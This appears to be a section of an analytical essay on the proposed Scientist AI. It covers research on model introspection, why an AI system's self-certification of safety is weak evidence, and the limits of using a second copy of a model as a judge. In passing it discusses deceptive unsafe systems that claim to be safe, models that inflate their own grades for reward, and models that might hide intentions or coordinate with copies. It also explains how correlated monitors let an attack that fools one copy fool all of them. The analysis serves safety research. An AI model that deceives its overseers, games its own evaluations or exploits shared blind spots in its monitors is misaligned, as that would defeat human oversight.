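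Networks can learn useful confidence estimates from questions with known answers, which is encouraging for the Scientist AI. Such training can satisfy consequence invariance, because a fixed answer key doesn't depend on the effects of the model's deployed answers. But these experiments compare answers with an answer key rather than with P_n, which nobody knows for questions about trivia or encryption code. The measured errors therefore mix the approximation gap with the evidence gap, and a Scientist AI might close the first without narrowing the second.

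People also already know the answers to these questions, whereas the engineer needs an estimate for an unfamiliar patch and the government needs one for a catastrophe that may never have happened. These models learned mainly by imitating text, while the 2026 design trains its Predictor from scratch on rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further with the Scientist AI's objective and data, then testing whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

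## Whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack

An outside model can learn from past results that a guardrail's intervals are too narrow for patches to encryption code. The guardrail's self-assessment is useful only if it contains information that an outside model couldn't find as easily. Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) illustrates it with hunger. A person knows she is hungry without observing herself, while others have to infer it from her face, her words or a medical measurement. A guardrail with privileged access to its own calculations might flag a weak estimate before any test exposed it.

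### Comparing a model with an outsider

Hunger is an imperfect comparison, since anyone who has a network's weights can repeat every calculation it makes. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore define introspection in an AI system as getting information about its internal states by a method more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A guardrail would qualify if one extra query to it identified its bad estimates better than any outside check that used no more computation.

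This definition is a reply to Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counted a weaker ability as minimal introspection. In their example, a language model used a sentence it had just written to correctly infer its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Song and colleagues compare this to measuring a sleeping patient's temperature and showing her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report that she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

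A model can therefore report correctly on itself without privileged access. Suppose a guardrail outputs "my ratings of encryption patches are unreliable". It might have based this on something in its own calculations, but it might also have inferred it from published research on automated code reviewers, or imitated human reviewers who are modest about their knowledge of encryption. Another model trained on the same text could do either of the last two just as well. Researchers therefore look for questions about a model that it answers better than an outsider with the same external data.

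Song and colleagues made this comparison for temperature. Four models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither group beat random guessing. The models apparently inferred the temperature from the style of the text.

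### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a positive result by asking models how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Typically, they give a model the start of a sentence and ask what the second character of its completion would be. The model has to answer without writing out the completion or any reasoning. The researchers then have it complete the sentence and compare the actual second character with its answer.

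Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a rival on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On datasets absent from the training, each model predicted itself better than its rival did:

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Rival's accuracy |
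|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain Llama's lead in predicting Llama. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without any questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about the old behaviour would have produced the opposite pattern.

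Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to comparisons of this kind because two models with different training data may be so unlike that each predicts the other badly, even if neither has any access to itself. Running the comparison in both directions doesn't rule this out. A fairer comparison would use a near twin of Llama, trained on the same data from a different random initialization. If the twin predicted Llama as well as Llama did, Llama's advantage over other models would come from resemblance rather than access to itself.

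Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the middle layers of the network might settle on "Fuji" and later layers might read off its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when the output was longer, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-simulation also has limited practical value, because an engineer who wants to know how a guardrail would rate a patch can submit the patch. Binder and colleagues concede that the same is true of their own tasks.

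Self-knowledge would be more useful for traits that take many runs to measure, but the evidence for it is weaker there. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict whether hints or follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure?", would sway its answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, concludes from a newer benchmark that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they respond to prompts), although performance doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

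Models can also describe habits they learned in training. As Lederman and Mahowald recount in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to favour risky decisions in 2025 and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. A model trained to write insecure code could also state that its code was insecure. These results alone don't establish privileged access, because anyone who read the training examples could draw the same conclusions. Such self-descriptions could still help a firm that bought a guardrail without seeing its training data.

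### Models that notice a change in their activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, studied internal states more directly by changing them and checking whether a model's reports changed to match. Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it read "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for "dust". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

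When Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and then named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept's word. In 100 trials without an injection, it reported no injected thoughts. The prompt was the same whether or not Lindsey injected a pattern, so an outsider with only the prompt could not have told these trials apart.

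Lindsey also tested two more mundane explanations. One was that the patterns make the model more inclined to answer "yes" in general, but they didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The other was that the model claims to detect a thought because doing so lets it mention the word, but the detection rate was still 18% when Lindsey invited it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

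However, the model failed on most trials. In one response after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the name of the concept can be verified, so a model's description of an injected thought as "overly intense" may be made up. All the models in the study predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two most capable did best, so newer models may succeed more often.

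In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered activations. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual.

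Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's model because it was unavailable outside Anthropic. A general alarm also wouldn't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, although injecting a "dust" pattern itself makes the model more likely to produce the word "dust". An alarm that went off whenever a guardrail's calculations were unusual could be useful to an engineer even if it involved no introspection in any deeper sense. But it would miss cases where the guardrail underrates the danger of a malicious patch while its calculations look ordinary.

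In other experiments, models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that much simpler programs could often do this from the input alone. One task used prompts that contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the learned fact held up in its own processing. Gemma 3-27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

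Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the outsider access to the activations as well. They showed the language model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. A linear classifier, which chooses using weighted sums of the activations, answered the same question. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, no better than chance. For the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

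The information was therefore present in the network long before the model could report it. Some was there before training, since the classifier scored 37.2% on a network with random weights. The model's own score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved the disturbance from layer 0 to layer 6. Under the definition based on computation, this probably isn't privileged access, because an outside tool that needs very little computation does better. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none.

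Aoki and colleagues asked whether models can control their activations as well as report them. In each session, a model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score based on its activations. It was told to raise the score but didn't know what the score measured. Four models showed only small and inconsistent effects. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who inspect networks, since a model that could control its activations might hide its intentions from them.

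### When a self-report counts as evidence

Šekrst's two conditions, that a statement be about the machine that produced it and that the reported state help to cause it, need a practical test. Šekrst proposes that a self-report is admissible as evidence about a system's inner states only if it meets three requirements:

- The answer stays the same when the framing changes but the question doesn't, even if the new framing presupposes a different answer.
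- "I" refers to the system that produced the report under all of those framings.
- Either no stage of training made the wording the system's default reply, or researchers can change the reply by changing an internal state while the prompt stays fixed.

An OLMo 2 model clearly failed the first requirement. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, so neither answer can be used as evidence.

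The requirement about framing has to be applied carefully to a Predictor, because a Predictor is supposed to treat a premise in factual form as true. The premise "given that this guardrail missed 40 of 50 harmful patches" ought to change its answer about the guardrail's reliability, whereas a chatbot that changes its answer because a prompt presupposes something is probably just complying. To test whether a Predictor meets the requirement, an engineer should change the wording or tone of the question without adding any evidence.

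For the requirement about internal states, Šekrst insists that researchers identify the state independently of the reports it produces. In one study that Šekrst discusses, researchers took the difference between a model's activations when it affirmed being conscious and when it denied it. Adding this difference to the activations changed the model's answers, but this shows only that the answers depend on whatever produces them. Lindsey's patterns for words such as "dust" meet the requirement better because they come from unrelated prompts. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's result as a real example of a report that depends on an internal state, though an unreliable and narrow one.

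To apply this to a guardrail that reports low confidence, researchers could look for an activation pattern that occurs when its repeated estimates disagree. If strengthening the pattern lowered the reported confidence, the report would depend on a state that the researchers had identified independently. They would still have to check whether the report was accurate, because Šekrst's requirements are necessary but not sufficient.

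### What a Predictor could know about itself

The Scientist AI's training data remove one source of false self-reports. A reviewer's remark "I find encryption hard" enters the data as a communication act, a record that someone said it, so if the design works, the Predictor has no reason to treat it as a description of itself. The Predictor can still infer things about itself from general knowledge of neural networks, as any well-informed outsider could.

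The Predictor also keeps no memory of past calculations, so it could have privileged access only to the one it is currently carrying out. If an engineer asks on Tuesday why it gave a patch a 3% risk on Monday, it has kept nothing from that calculation, though the engineer can repeat it and record the activations.

Training also doesn't encourage the model to develop such access, and could even penalize it, because the model's weights are not among the facts it learns to explain. Suppose that 30% of the networks this training might produce underrate the risk of encryption patches. If the data don't reveal which network will result, P_n for the claim "the network from this training run underrates encryption patches" is 30%. Now suppose that the actual network does underrate them, and that its calculations reflect this, so it answers 90%. That answer is closer to the truth, but the training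 objective treats it as 60 percentage points too high.

Estimates of computational uncertainty are a partial exception. When a user asks whether P_n for a patch is below 5%, the Predictor's answer should depend on how well it has approximated P_n. A network might answer better if it could use signs of trouble in its own calculation, such as two theories it had failed to reconcile. The question doesn't mention the system, so the network can use this information without recognising that the information is about itself.

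### Whether to train a Predictor to introspect

Developers could try to train for more than this. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes training a model on many questions about itself with known answers, in the hope that it will then answer other questions about itself truthfully. Perez and Long wanted to learn whether AI systems have feelings or desires. A government would be more interested in hidden goals or a tendency to underrate certain harms, which ordinary tests might never reveal. If introspection worked, the government could ask the model about these directly and do much less inspection.

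Developers can't easily tell whether the training has carried over. They can check whether a network correctly predicts its rating of a patch, but they can't check its answer about hidden goals in the same way. The models that Binder and colleagues trained improved on one task similar to their training, but not consistently on other tests of self-knowledge. Training on deliberate changes to activations may be more promising. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach models to report internal signals, which made the models rely less on other information that correlated with those signals.

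Rewarding a network for predicting its own ratings also rewards it for making those ratings easier to predict, for example by rounding every risk to 1% or 5%. Binder and colleagues considered this possibility, and their result held when they compared models whose answers were about equally varied. But self-prediction would still conflict with the training objective Bengio and colleagues want, which depends only on the fixed dataset and the prior, not on the network's current ratings.

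Developers could follow that rule by recording one network's ratings and adding them to the dataset for the next. The new network would then learn about its predecessor, as an outsider would. To learn about itself, it would need training that changes as its own weights change.

Introspection also conflicts with leaving the system out of its predictions. To answer a question about itself by introspection, a network has to connect the description in the query with the calculation it is performing, and the 2025 rule was meant to make that connection harder. Binder and colleagues warn that introspective models might infer how people are testing them, or coordinate with copies of themselves without communicating. Their trained models showed no clear gain in coordination or in hiding their abilities, so the danger is still speculative. The 2026 design conflicts less with introspection but doesn't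 need it, because its Predictor can forecast the effects of its released answers without identifying them as its own.

For these reasons, the case for training a Predictor to introspect seems weak at present. An engineer who wants to know whether a 3% estimate is close to P_n can ask about P_n. Developers who want information from inside the network can train a separate classifier on its activations, as Rubin and colleagues did. This doesn't require the Predictor to recognise itself.

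## Why a system's own certificate proves little

A government considering a guardrail needs a reason to trust the whole system, not just one estimate. The system's own statement that it is safe is the easiest evidence to get and to cite, as Šekrst remarks of self-reports generally.

The value of the statement depends on how often safe and unsafe systems would make it. In this invented example, officials start out 90% confident that the system is safe. Safe systems answer "I am safe" 99% of the time, and unsafe ones do so 95% of the time. After hearing that answer, the officials should put the chance that the system is safe at

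0.90 × 0.99 / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 90.4%

If safe and unsafe systems gave the answer equally often, the figure would stay at 90%. An admission of danger has a much larger effect. Safe systems make one 1% of the time and unsafe systems 5%, so the figure falls to

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 64%

The two answers differ so much because evidence multiplies the odds of safety by a likelihood ratio, the probability that a safe system gives the answer divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. For "I am safe" the ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04. Even if safe systems always gave that answer, the ratio would be only 1/0.95, and the officials' confidence that the system is safe would reach only 90.5%. The effect of an admission has no such limit. If safe systems never admitted danger, a single admission would prove the system unsafe.

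Asking repeatedly adds no evidence, because a system without memory gives the same answer to the same question every time. An official who treated 100 identical answers as independent would mistakenly multiply the odds by 1.04 a hundred times and end up 99.8% confident.

A system's admission that it is unsafe can be worthless too. If a leading question can draw that admission equally well from safe and unsafe systems, the likelihood ratio is 1. If developers retrain a model until it calls itself safe, they may only teach an unsafe model to give the same answer as a safe one.

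### An honest system can give the same answer

The 95% needn't involve much lying. Half of the unsafe systems might be deceptive and always claim to be safe, while the other half might be honest but unaware of their flaw, and claim to be safe 90% of the time. If the officials could rule out deception by other means, their confidence would rise from 90% to 94.7%, assuming that safe systems are never deceptive. The system's statement would then raise it only to 95.2%, so nearly all of the gain would come from the evidence of honesty.

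If a safe Scientist AI and a dangerous one come from the same training and both match P_n, they should also give the same figure for their own danger, because P_n reflects only what such training tends to produce. The officials could learn something about the training method from that figure, but only if they already trusted the network to match P_n.

### Ordering up favourable evidence

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum describes a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. Disobedience means death, so the king will hear the same sort of stories either way. Even if every story is true, hearing them gives the king no more reason than before to believe that the jester is a ladies' man.

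Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator knows in advance that the inquiry can't count against the claim, yet expects it to support the claim if the claim is true. Apart from special cases such as memory loss, Titelbaum argues, no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation to succeed. A developer who trains a model on dialogues in which it calls itself safe and then asks it whether it is safe is in much the same position as the king.

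Large organisations can easily miss this because different people write the dialogues, train the model, question it and cite its answers. Šekrst calls the result "evidential laundering", in which people treat a trained statement as if it were independent of its training. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. Likewise, if a chatbot is trained to end every answer with "I can make mistakes", the disclaimer isn't evidence of any particular mistake.

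### A gauge that checks itself

In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the later debate, including a less obvious form of self-certification that Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. In his example, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked whether it is accurate. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

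This is called bootstrapping, because Roxanne has built a track record by checking a source against itself. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes, her gauge and her inductive reasoning are all reliable, so her conclusion seems justified under reliabilism. Titelbaum adds that she may not need induction. If she already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" from a single reading that it was always right.

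An official could do the same with a guardrail by taking 1,000 patches that it rated harmless, asking it whether each one is harmless, and recording 1,000 successes. A guardrail that always repeats its ratings gets a perfect score whether or not they are accurate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A dipstick gives Roxanne a real test because it measures the fuel without using the gauge. If a reliable gauge matches the dipstick 99% of the time and an unreliable one matches it half the time, ten independent matches in a row multiply the odds that the gauge is reliable by

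(0.99 / 0.50)^10 ≈ 926

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* recounts his version, in which a person looks at a series of coloured cards, judges each one to be red because it looks red, and concludes that their colour vision works.

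An obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. As Wright (2011) explains in *Frictional Coherentism*, though, it is hard to see how anyone could learn that perception is reliable without relying on perception. But dropping the requirement seems to permit Roxanne's reasoning again.

The philosopher David James Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, and that its own reliability is only a special case. If he is right, identifying the guardrail by its checksum makes the question clear but doesn't make the answer any more useful to someone who has no reason yet to trust the guardrail.

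### Alston's defence of circular arguments

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gave the classic defence of some arguments of this kind. Someone testing whether perception is reliable might check a friend's report of a goldfinch outside the kitchen window by looking. Using a camera would still rely on perception, since somebody has to look at the photograph. An argument from such checks to the reliability of perception isn't logically circular, because "perception is reliable" isn't one of its premises. But anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception, so Alston called the argument epistemically circular.

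He nevertheless held that the argument could justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing it is there, provided there is no reason for doubt. The observer can then be justified in each such belief without first showing that perception is reliable, and enough successful observations can support the conclusion that it is. If a rule demanded proof of reliability first, that proof would need a further proof to support it, and so on without end.

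But Alston conceded that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts its conclusion, because that person will also doubt the premises. In later work that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he added that defenders of crystal-ball gazing could use the same kind of argument. Such an argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that accepting such arguments as justification has worse consequences than even Alston thought.

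A government deciding whether to adopt a guardrail is in the doubter's position, so it can't use Alston's defence. A firm that has used the guardrail for a year is more exposed to circular reasoning, because it already relies on the guardrail in practice. Roxanne's method could turn the firm's habit of trusting the guardrail into an explicit belief that the guardrail is reliable, without adding any evidence. This is a good reason to test a system before people depend on it.

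### Trust that nobody can avoid

Many philosophers reply that everyone has to trust some sources without proof. Alston later argued that people have no alternative to relying on practices firmly rooted in their lives, such as perception and memory. Wright holds that people are entitled to take certain things for granted, since refusing would lead to "cognitive paralysis". Critics answer that these arguments show only that the trust is practical, not that the source is accurate.

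Even if the reply works for perception, it does little to justify trusting a machine. Officials can't stop using their eyes and memory, but they can decline to use a guardrail and still reason well. Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use information from that source. A guardrail that rates patches isn't basic, because engineers can run the patches on an isolated computer and see what breaks. They have to trust their own eyes to do this, but they would have to do that anyway.

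A forecaster is harder to assess when it is so advanced that nobody else can judge its claims. If such a system estimates the risk of a catastrophe over ten years, nobody can compare the estimate with the outcome for years, and every serious argument available to officials might rely on the system. The system would then be close to a basic source on that question. But the government could still choose not to act on the forecast, and the lack of any outside check is a reason for caution.

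### What coherence can catch

Another reply is that beliefs gain support by fitting together. Ernest Sosa holds that animal knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source, while reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of why the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' objection that Roxanne can reach reflective knowledge by the same steps as before, because her belief that the gauge is reliable fits well with her beliefs about full tanks.

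Coherence is more useful to an outsider who can look for contradictions. A guardrail that gives a patch a 3% chance of causing damage and an 80% chance of causing none has made a mistake, since the two should add up to 100%. This test differs from Roxanne's because a bad system can fail it.

But it detects some faults much better than others. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that if vision made random errors, people would soon notice that their beliefs conflicted. Systematic errors may never conflict. Suppose a guardrail has a 90% chance of being sound, a 5% chance of making random errors and a 5% chance of consistently underrating one kind of attack. A consistency test might pass 95% of sound guardrails, 20% of those with random errors and 95% of those with the consistent bias. The probabilities after a pass would be:

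| Condition of the guardrail | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 93.7% |
| Random errors | 5% | 1.1% |
| Consistent bias | 5% | 5.2% |

The pass is worthwhile evidence, but it slightly raises the probability of the fault that consistency can't reveal.

### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Self-certification also brings to mind Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he proved in 1931. The theorem applies to formal theories that contain basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove its own consistency.

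Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Write □P for "the theory proves P". Löb's theorem states:

if the theory proves (□P → P), then it proves P

The formula □P → P means that if the theory proves P, then P is true. A theory can prove this formula only when it can already prove P. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. Gödel's result follows by letting P be "0 = 1". The formula then means that the theory is consistent, and a theory that proved it would also prove that 0 = 1.

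Even without these theorems, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. For the theories Gödel's theorem covers, such a proof would show that the theory is inconsistent, since no consistent theory among them can prove its own consistency.

The theorems still allow many claims about a system to be proved or tested. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, although people then have to trust the stronger theory. Engineers can prove particular facts about a program, such as that it never returns a probability above 1. Whether a guardrail misses fewer than 1% of harmful patches is an empirical question, and no theorem prevents testers from collecting evidence about it or the guardrail from estimating it accurately. A guardrail's own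 certificate is weak evidence because bad guardrails could issue it too, and this weakness doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

### When a system reports that it is unreliable

Officials can learn from a system's report of its own unreliability without trusting the report, just as they did from the admission of danger. The report seems to undermine itself because, if the system's outputs can't be trusted, neither can the report.

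Officials may not know whether a system answers yes-or-no questions well or at random. If they ask it whether its answers are random, a random system will say "yes" half the time, while a good one might say it, for example, 5% of the time. If the officials were 90% confident that the system was good, a "yes" should lower their confidence to about 47%. A random system gives the correct answer only by chance, but its "yes" is still evidence that it is random, because random systems say "yes" more often than good ones.

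Most admissions are narrower and don't apply to themselves. For example, "My ratings of encryption patches are unreliable" is not itself a rating of an encryption patch. An engineer who has reason to believe it should rely less on the 3% estimate for such a patch and more on other information. If the firm's records show that 6% of encryption patches cause damage, the engineer should raise their own estimate from 3% towards 6%.

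Philosophers call the admission higher-order evidence, because it is about whether some reasoning was sound. First-order evidence, such as the code in the patch, is about the question itself. The two can conflict within a single system. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that correctly finds a security flaw in some software. A highly reliable evaluator then warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective, but this time the warning is wrong. The agent's self-check accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

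Agolli calls this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also judging that one isn't justified in believing it. Philosophers disagree about how the agent should respond. Some think the warning removes the justification for the belief. Titelbaum thinks the agent should instead give up the mistaken judgment about justification, and others think the belief and the judgment can both be rational. One worry about this last view is that the agent could bootstrap by inferring that its conclusion is true, that the warning must therefore be misleading, and that it can dismiss every later warning in the same way.

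### Why a rejected answer can still be worth keeping

An agent that can't distinguish good warnings from bad ones usually does best to obey them. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each drawn a warning. Of these, 100 are well-founded, meaning they came from sound reasoning, and the other 900 are ill-founded. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each ill-founded one. Dropping every conclusion scores 0, while keeping them all scores −800.

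The result changes if the agent has an internal signal that its self-check can't use. In the example, the signal is present for 95 of the well-founded conclusions and 45 of the ill-founded ones. Keeping those 140 and dropping the rest scores 50. The self-check has different information, such as the result of a partial check of the reasoning, and divides the 140 as follows:

| Self-check's verdict | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
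|---|---|---|
| Approved | 38 | 1 |
| Rejected | 57 | 44 |

Of the 101 rejected conclusions, 44 are ill-founded, compared with only one of the 39 approved. A rejection is therefore a useful warning, but the other 57 rejected conclusions are well-founded, and the agent's score would fall from 50 to 37 if it dropped all 101. The self-check is correct on 920 of the original 1,000 conclusions, but this doesn't justify giving it a veto, because it is wrong in more than half of the cases where it would overrule the agent.

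The rejections are more valuable as a guide to what needs checking. Suppose the agent has to report its conclusions to other investigators, with the same scoring, and can pay 0.2 points to find out whether a conclusion is well-founded before reporting it. The 140 reports then score:

- 50 if it checks none of them
- 67 if it checks all of them
- 73.8 if it checks only the 101 that the self-check rejected

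Agolli made up these numbers to show what is possible. In one study Agolli cites, a classifier that read a language model's internal states detected the model's wrong answers better than the model did when asked. But no study has yet shown that a current system both uses a signal of sound reasoning to guide what it keeps and can't use that signal when it checks itself.

### Rewarding agreement destroys the warning

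A developer may think a system is broken if it keeps conclusions its own self-check rejects, and may try to fix it by rewarding agreement between the two in training. The system could earn that reward by reasoning better or by learning to approve everything it keeps. In the second case, the self-check would approve all 140 conclusions, including the 45 ill-founded ones, and nobody could tell from its verdicts which 101 needed checking. The measured rate of disagreement would drop to zero, but the best available score would fall from 73.8 to 67.

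A self-check that always repeats the system's decision adds no information. Agolli cites a 2025 study by David Africa and Hans Ting that found a related problem in language models. When a model's own grades determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

Training for agreement could also teach the system to drop good answers when its self-check wrongly rejects them. Agolli cites evidence that models prompted to review their answers without outside feedback change correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A developer can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the answer or the self-check needs correcting. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a firm paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The self-check is right to reject this conclusion,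 and the agent should drop it.

Developers can find out which is more reliable by comparing both with the facts over many cases. Agolli points out that this isn't bootstrapping, because the evidence doesn't come from the method under test. Developers could then let the self-check use the agent's internal signal as one input while keeping its own independent checks.

A Scientist AI could face a similar conflict. Q might estimate a patch's risk at 3% and also report an 80% chance that P_n for the patch is above 5%. The two answers can't both be right, because the second implies that P_n averages more than 4%. The 2026 training objective trains each answer towards its own correct value, so the conflict should disappear as both improve. Adding a reward for making the answers match could instead teach Q to report less uncertainty about the 3% estimate.

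Agolli also argues that a self-check can have more authority over a system's actions than over its conclusions. If the guardrail gives both figures for a patch, the engineer can hold the patch for human review before anyone knows which figure is wrong.

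## Using a second copy of the system as the judge

A check that only repeats an answer is useless, so developers may want something other than the answering system to do the checking. The easiest option is to run a second copy of the same model, so that one copy answers the question and the other judges the answer. Both versions of the Scientist AI proposal include such a judge.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had the second instance assess whether showing people the first one's answer might cause harm or violate ethical constraints. If a forecast would sway an election, for example, nobody receives it. The second instance only decides whether people see the forecast and can't change it. The paper also suggests guarding a Scientist AI with another instance of the same framework, "adding redundancy when the stakes are high".

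In the 2026 design, the same Predictor acts as the judge by answering a further query. The guardrail uses this query to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and blocks the answer if the added risk reaches the threshold α. Bengio and colleagues allow the query to include earlier queries, so the judge can take into account a series of questions that look harmless individually.

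### What the second instance can see

Suppose the first instance follows the 2025 rule and leaves itself out of a forecast about a bank.

1. It estimates the bank's chance of failing this month on the premise that nobody reads the answer, and returns 6%.
2. The Scaffold writes that answer into a new query as an event: "A forecasting service publishes a figure of 6% for this bank on Monday."
3. The second instance estimates the bank's chance of failing if that happens. It returns 25%, because some depositors will withdraw their money.
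4. It also estimates the chance if the service publishes nothing, and returns 6%. Publication adds a lot of risk, so the Scaffold withholds the forecast.

The new query describes the first answer like a newspaper report, with a source, a date and content. It no longer includes the condition that the answer has no influence, so a question that was meaningless under self-exclusion is now meaningful.

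The second instance's verdict can also affect the world. If the service publishes forecasts for every other bank, depositors may take its silence about this one as bad news. The 2025 proposal doesn't account for this, but the 2026 comparison does, because its estimate for withholding the answer includes the effects of silence. If depositors did react this way, the estimate in step 4 would be higher than 6%.

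The judge is most useful when a correct answer is dangerous. In the toxin example, the first estimate (55%) was about chemistry, while the guardrail's estimate (30%) was about what people would do with the information. The guardrail could therefore detect the danger even if the chemistry was entirely correct.

A second copy is much less useful when the danger is that the first answer is wrong. Suppose the first copy estimates a 0.3% chance that a malicious patch will cause damage, although a better-informed reviewer would estimate 20%. The engineer will install the patch on seeing the estimate, so the harm from releasing the estimate is mostly the harm from the patch. To estimate that harm, the second copy has to assess the patch itself, and because it has the same weights, it also gets 0.3%.

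### How often two judges miss the same harm

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical guidance units running the same software, so that one could take over if the other failed. Less than a minute into the flight, the software in both units failed to convert a number that was too large for the space allotted to it. The units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A spare unit protects against a broken chip, but not against a fault in software that both units run.

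The cost of shared faults is easy to calculate. Suppose two judges each miss 5% of harmful patches, and a firm blocks a patch if either judge objects. A harmful patch gets through only if both miss it. If p is each judge's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Both miss | Second misses, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
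| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 100% |

One judge alone lets through 50 of 1,000 harmful patches. Adding a second judge would cut that to two or three if its errors were independent of the first judge's, and to 26 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. A second judge that always agreed with the first would still let through all 50.

Two instances of a Scientist AI that receive the same query belong in the last row, since they are supposed to give identical outputs. Rewording the query may expose an unstable estimate, but not a blind spot that the weights produce under every wording. A patch that fools one copy under a given query also fools every other copy, which helps attackers.

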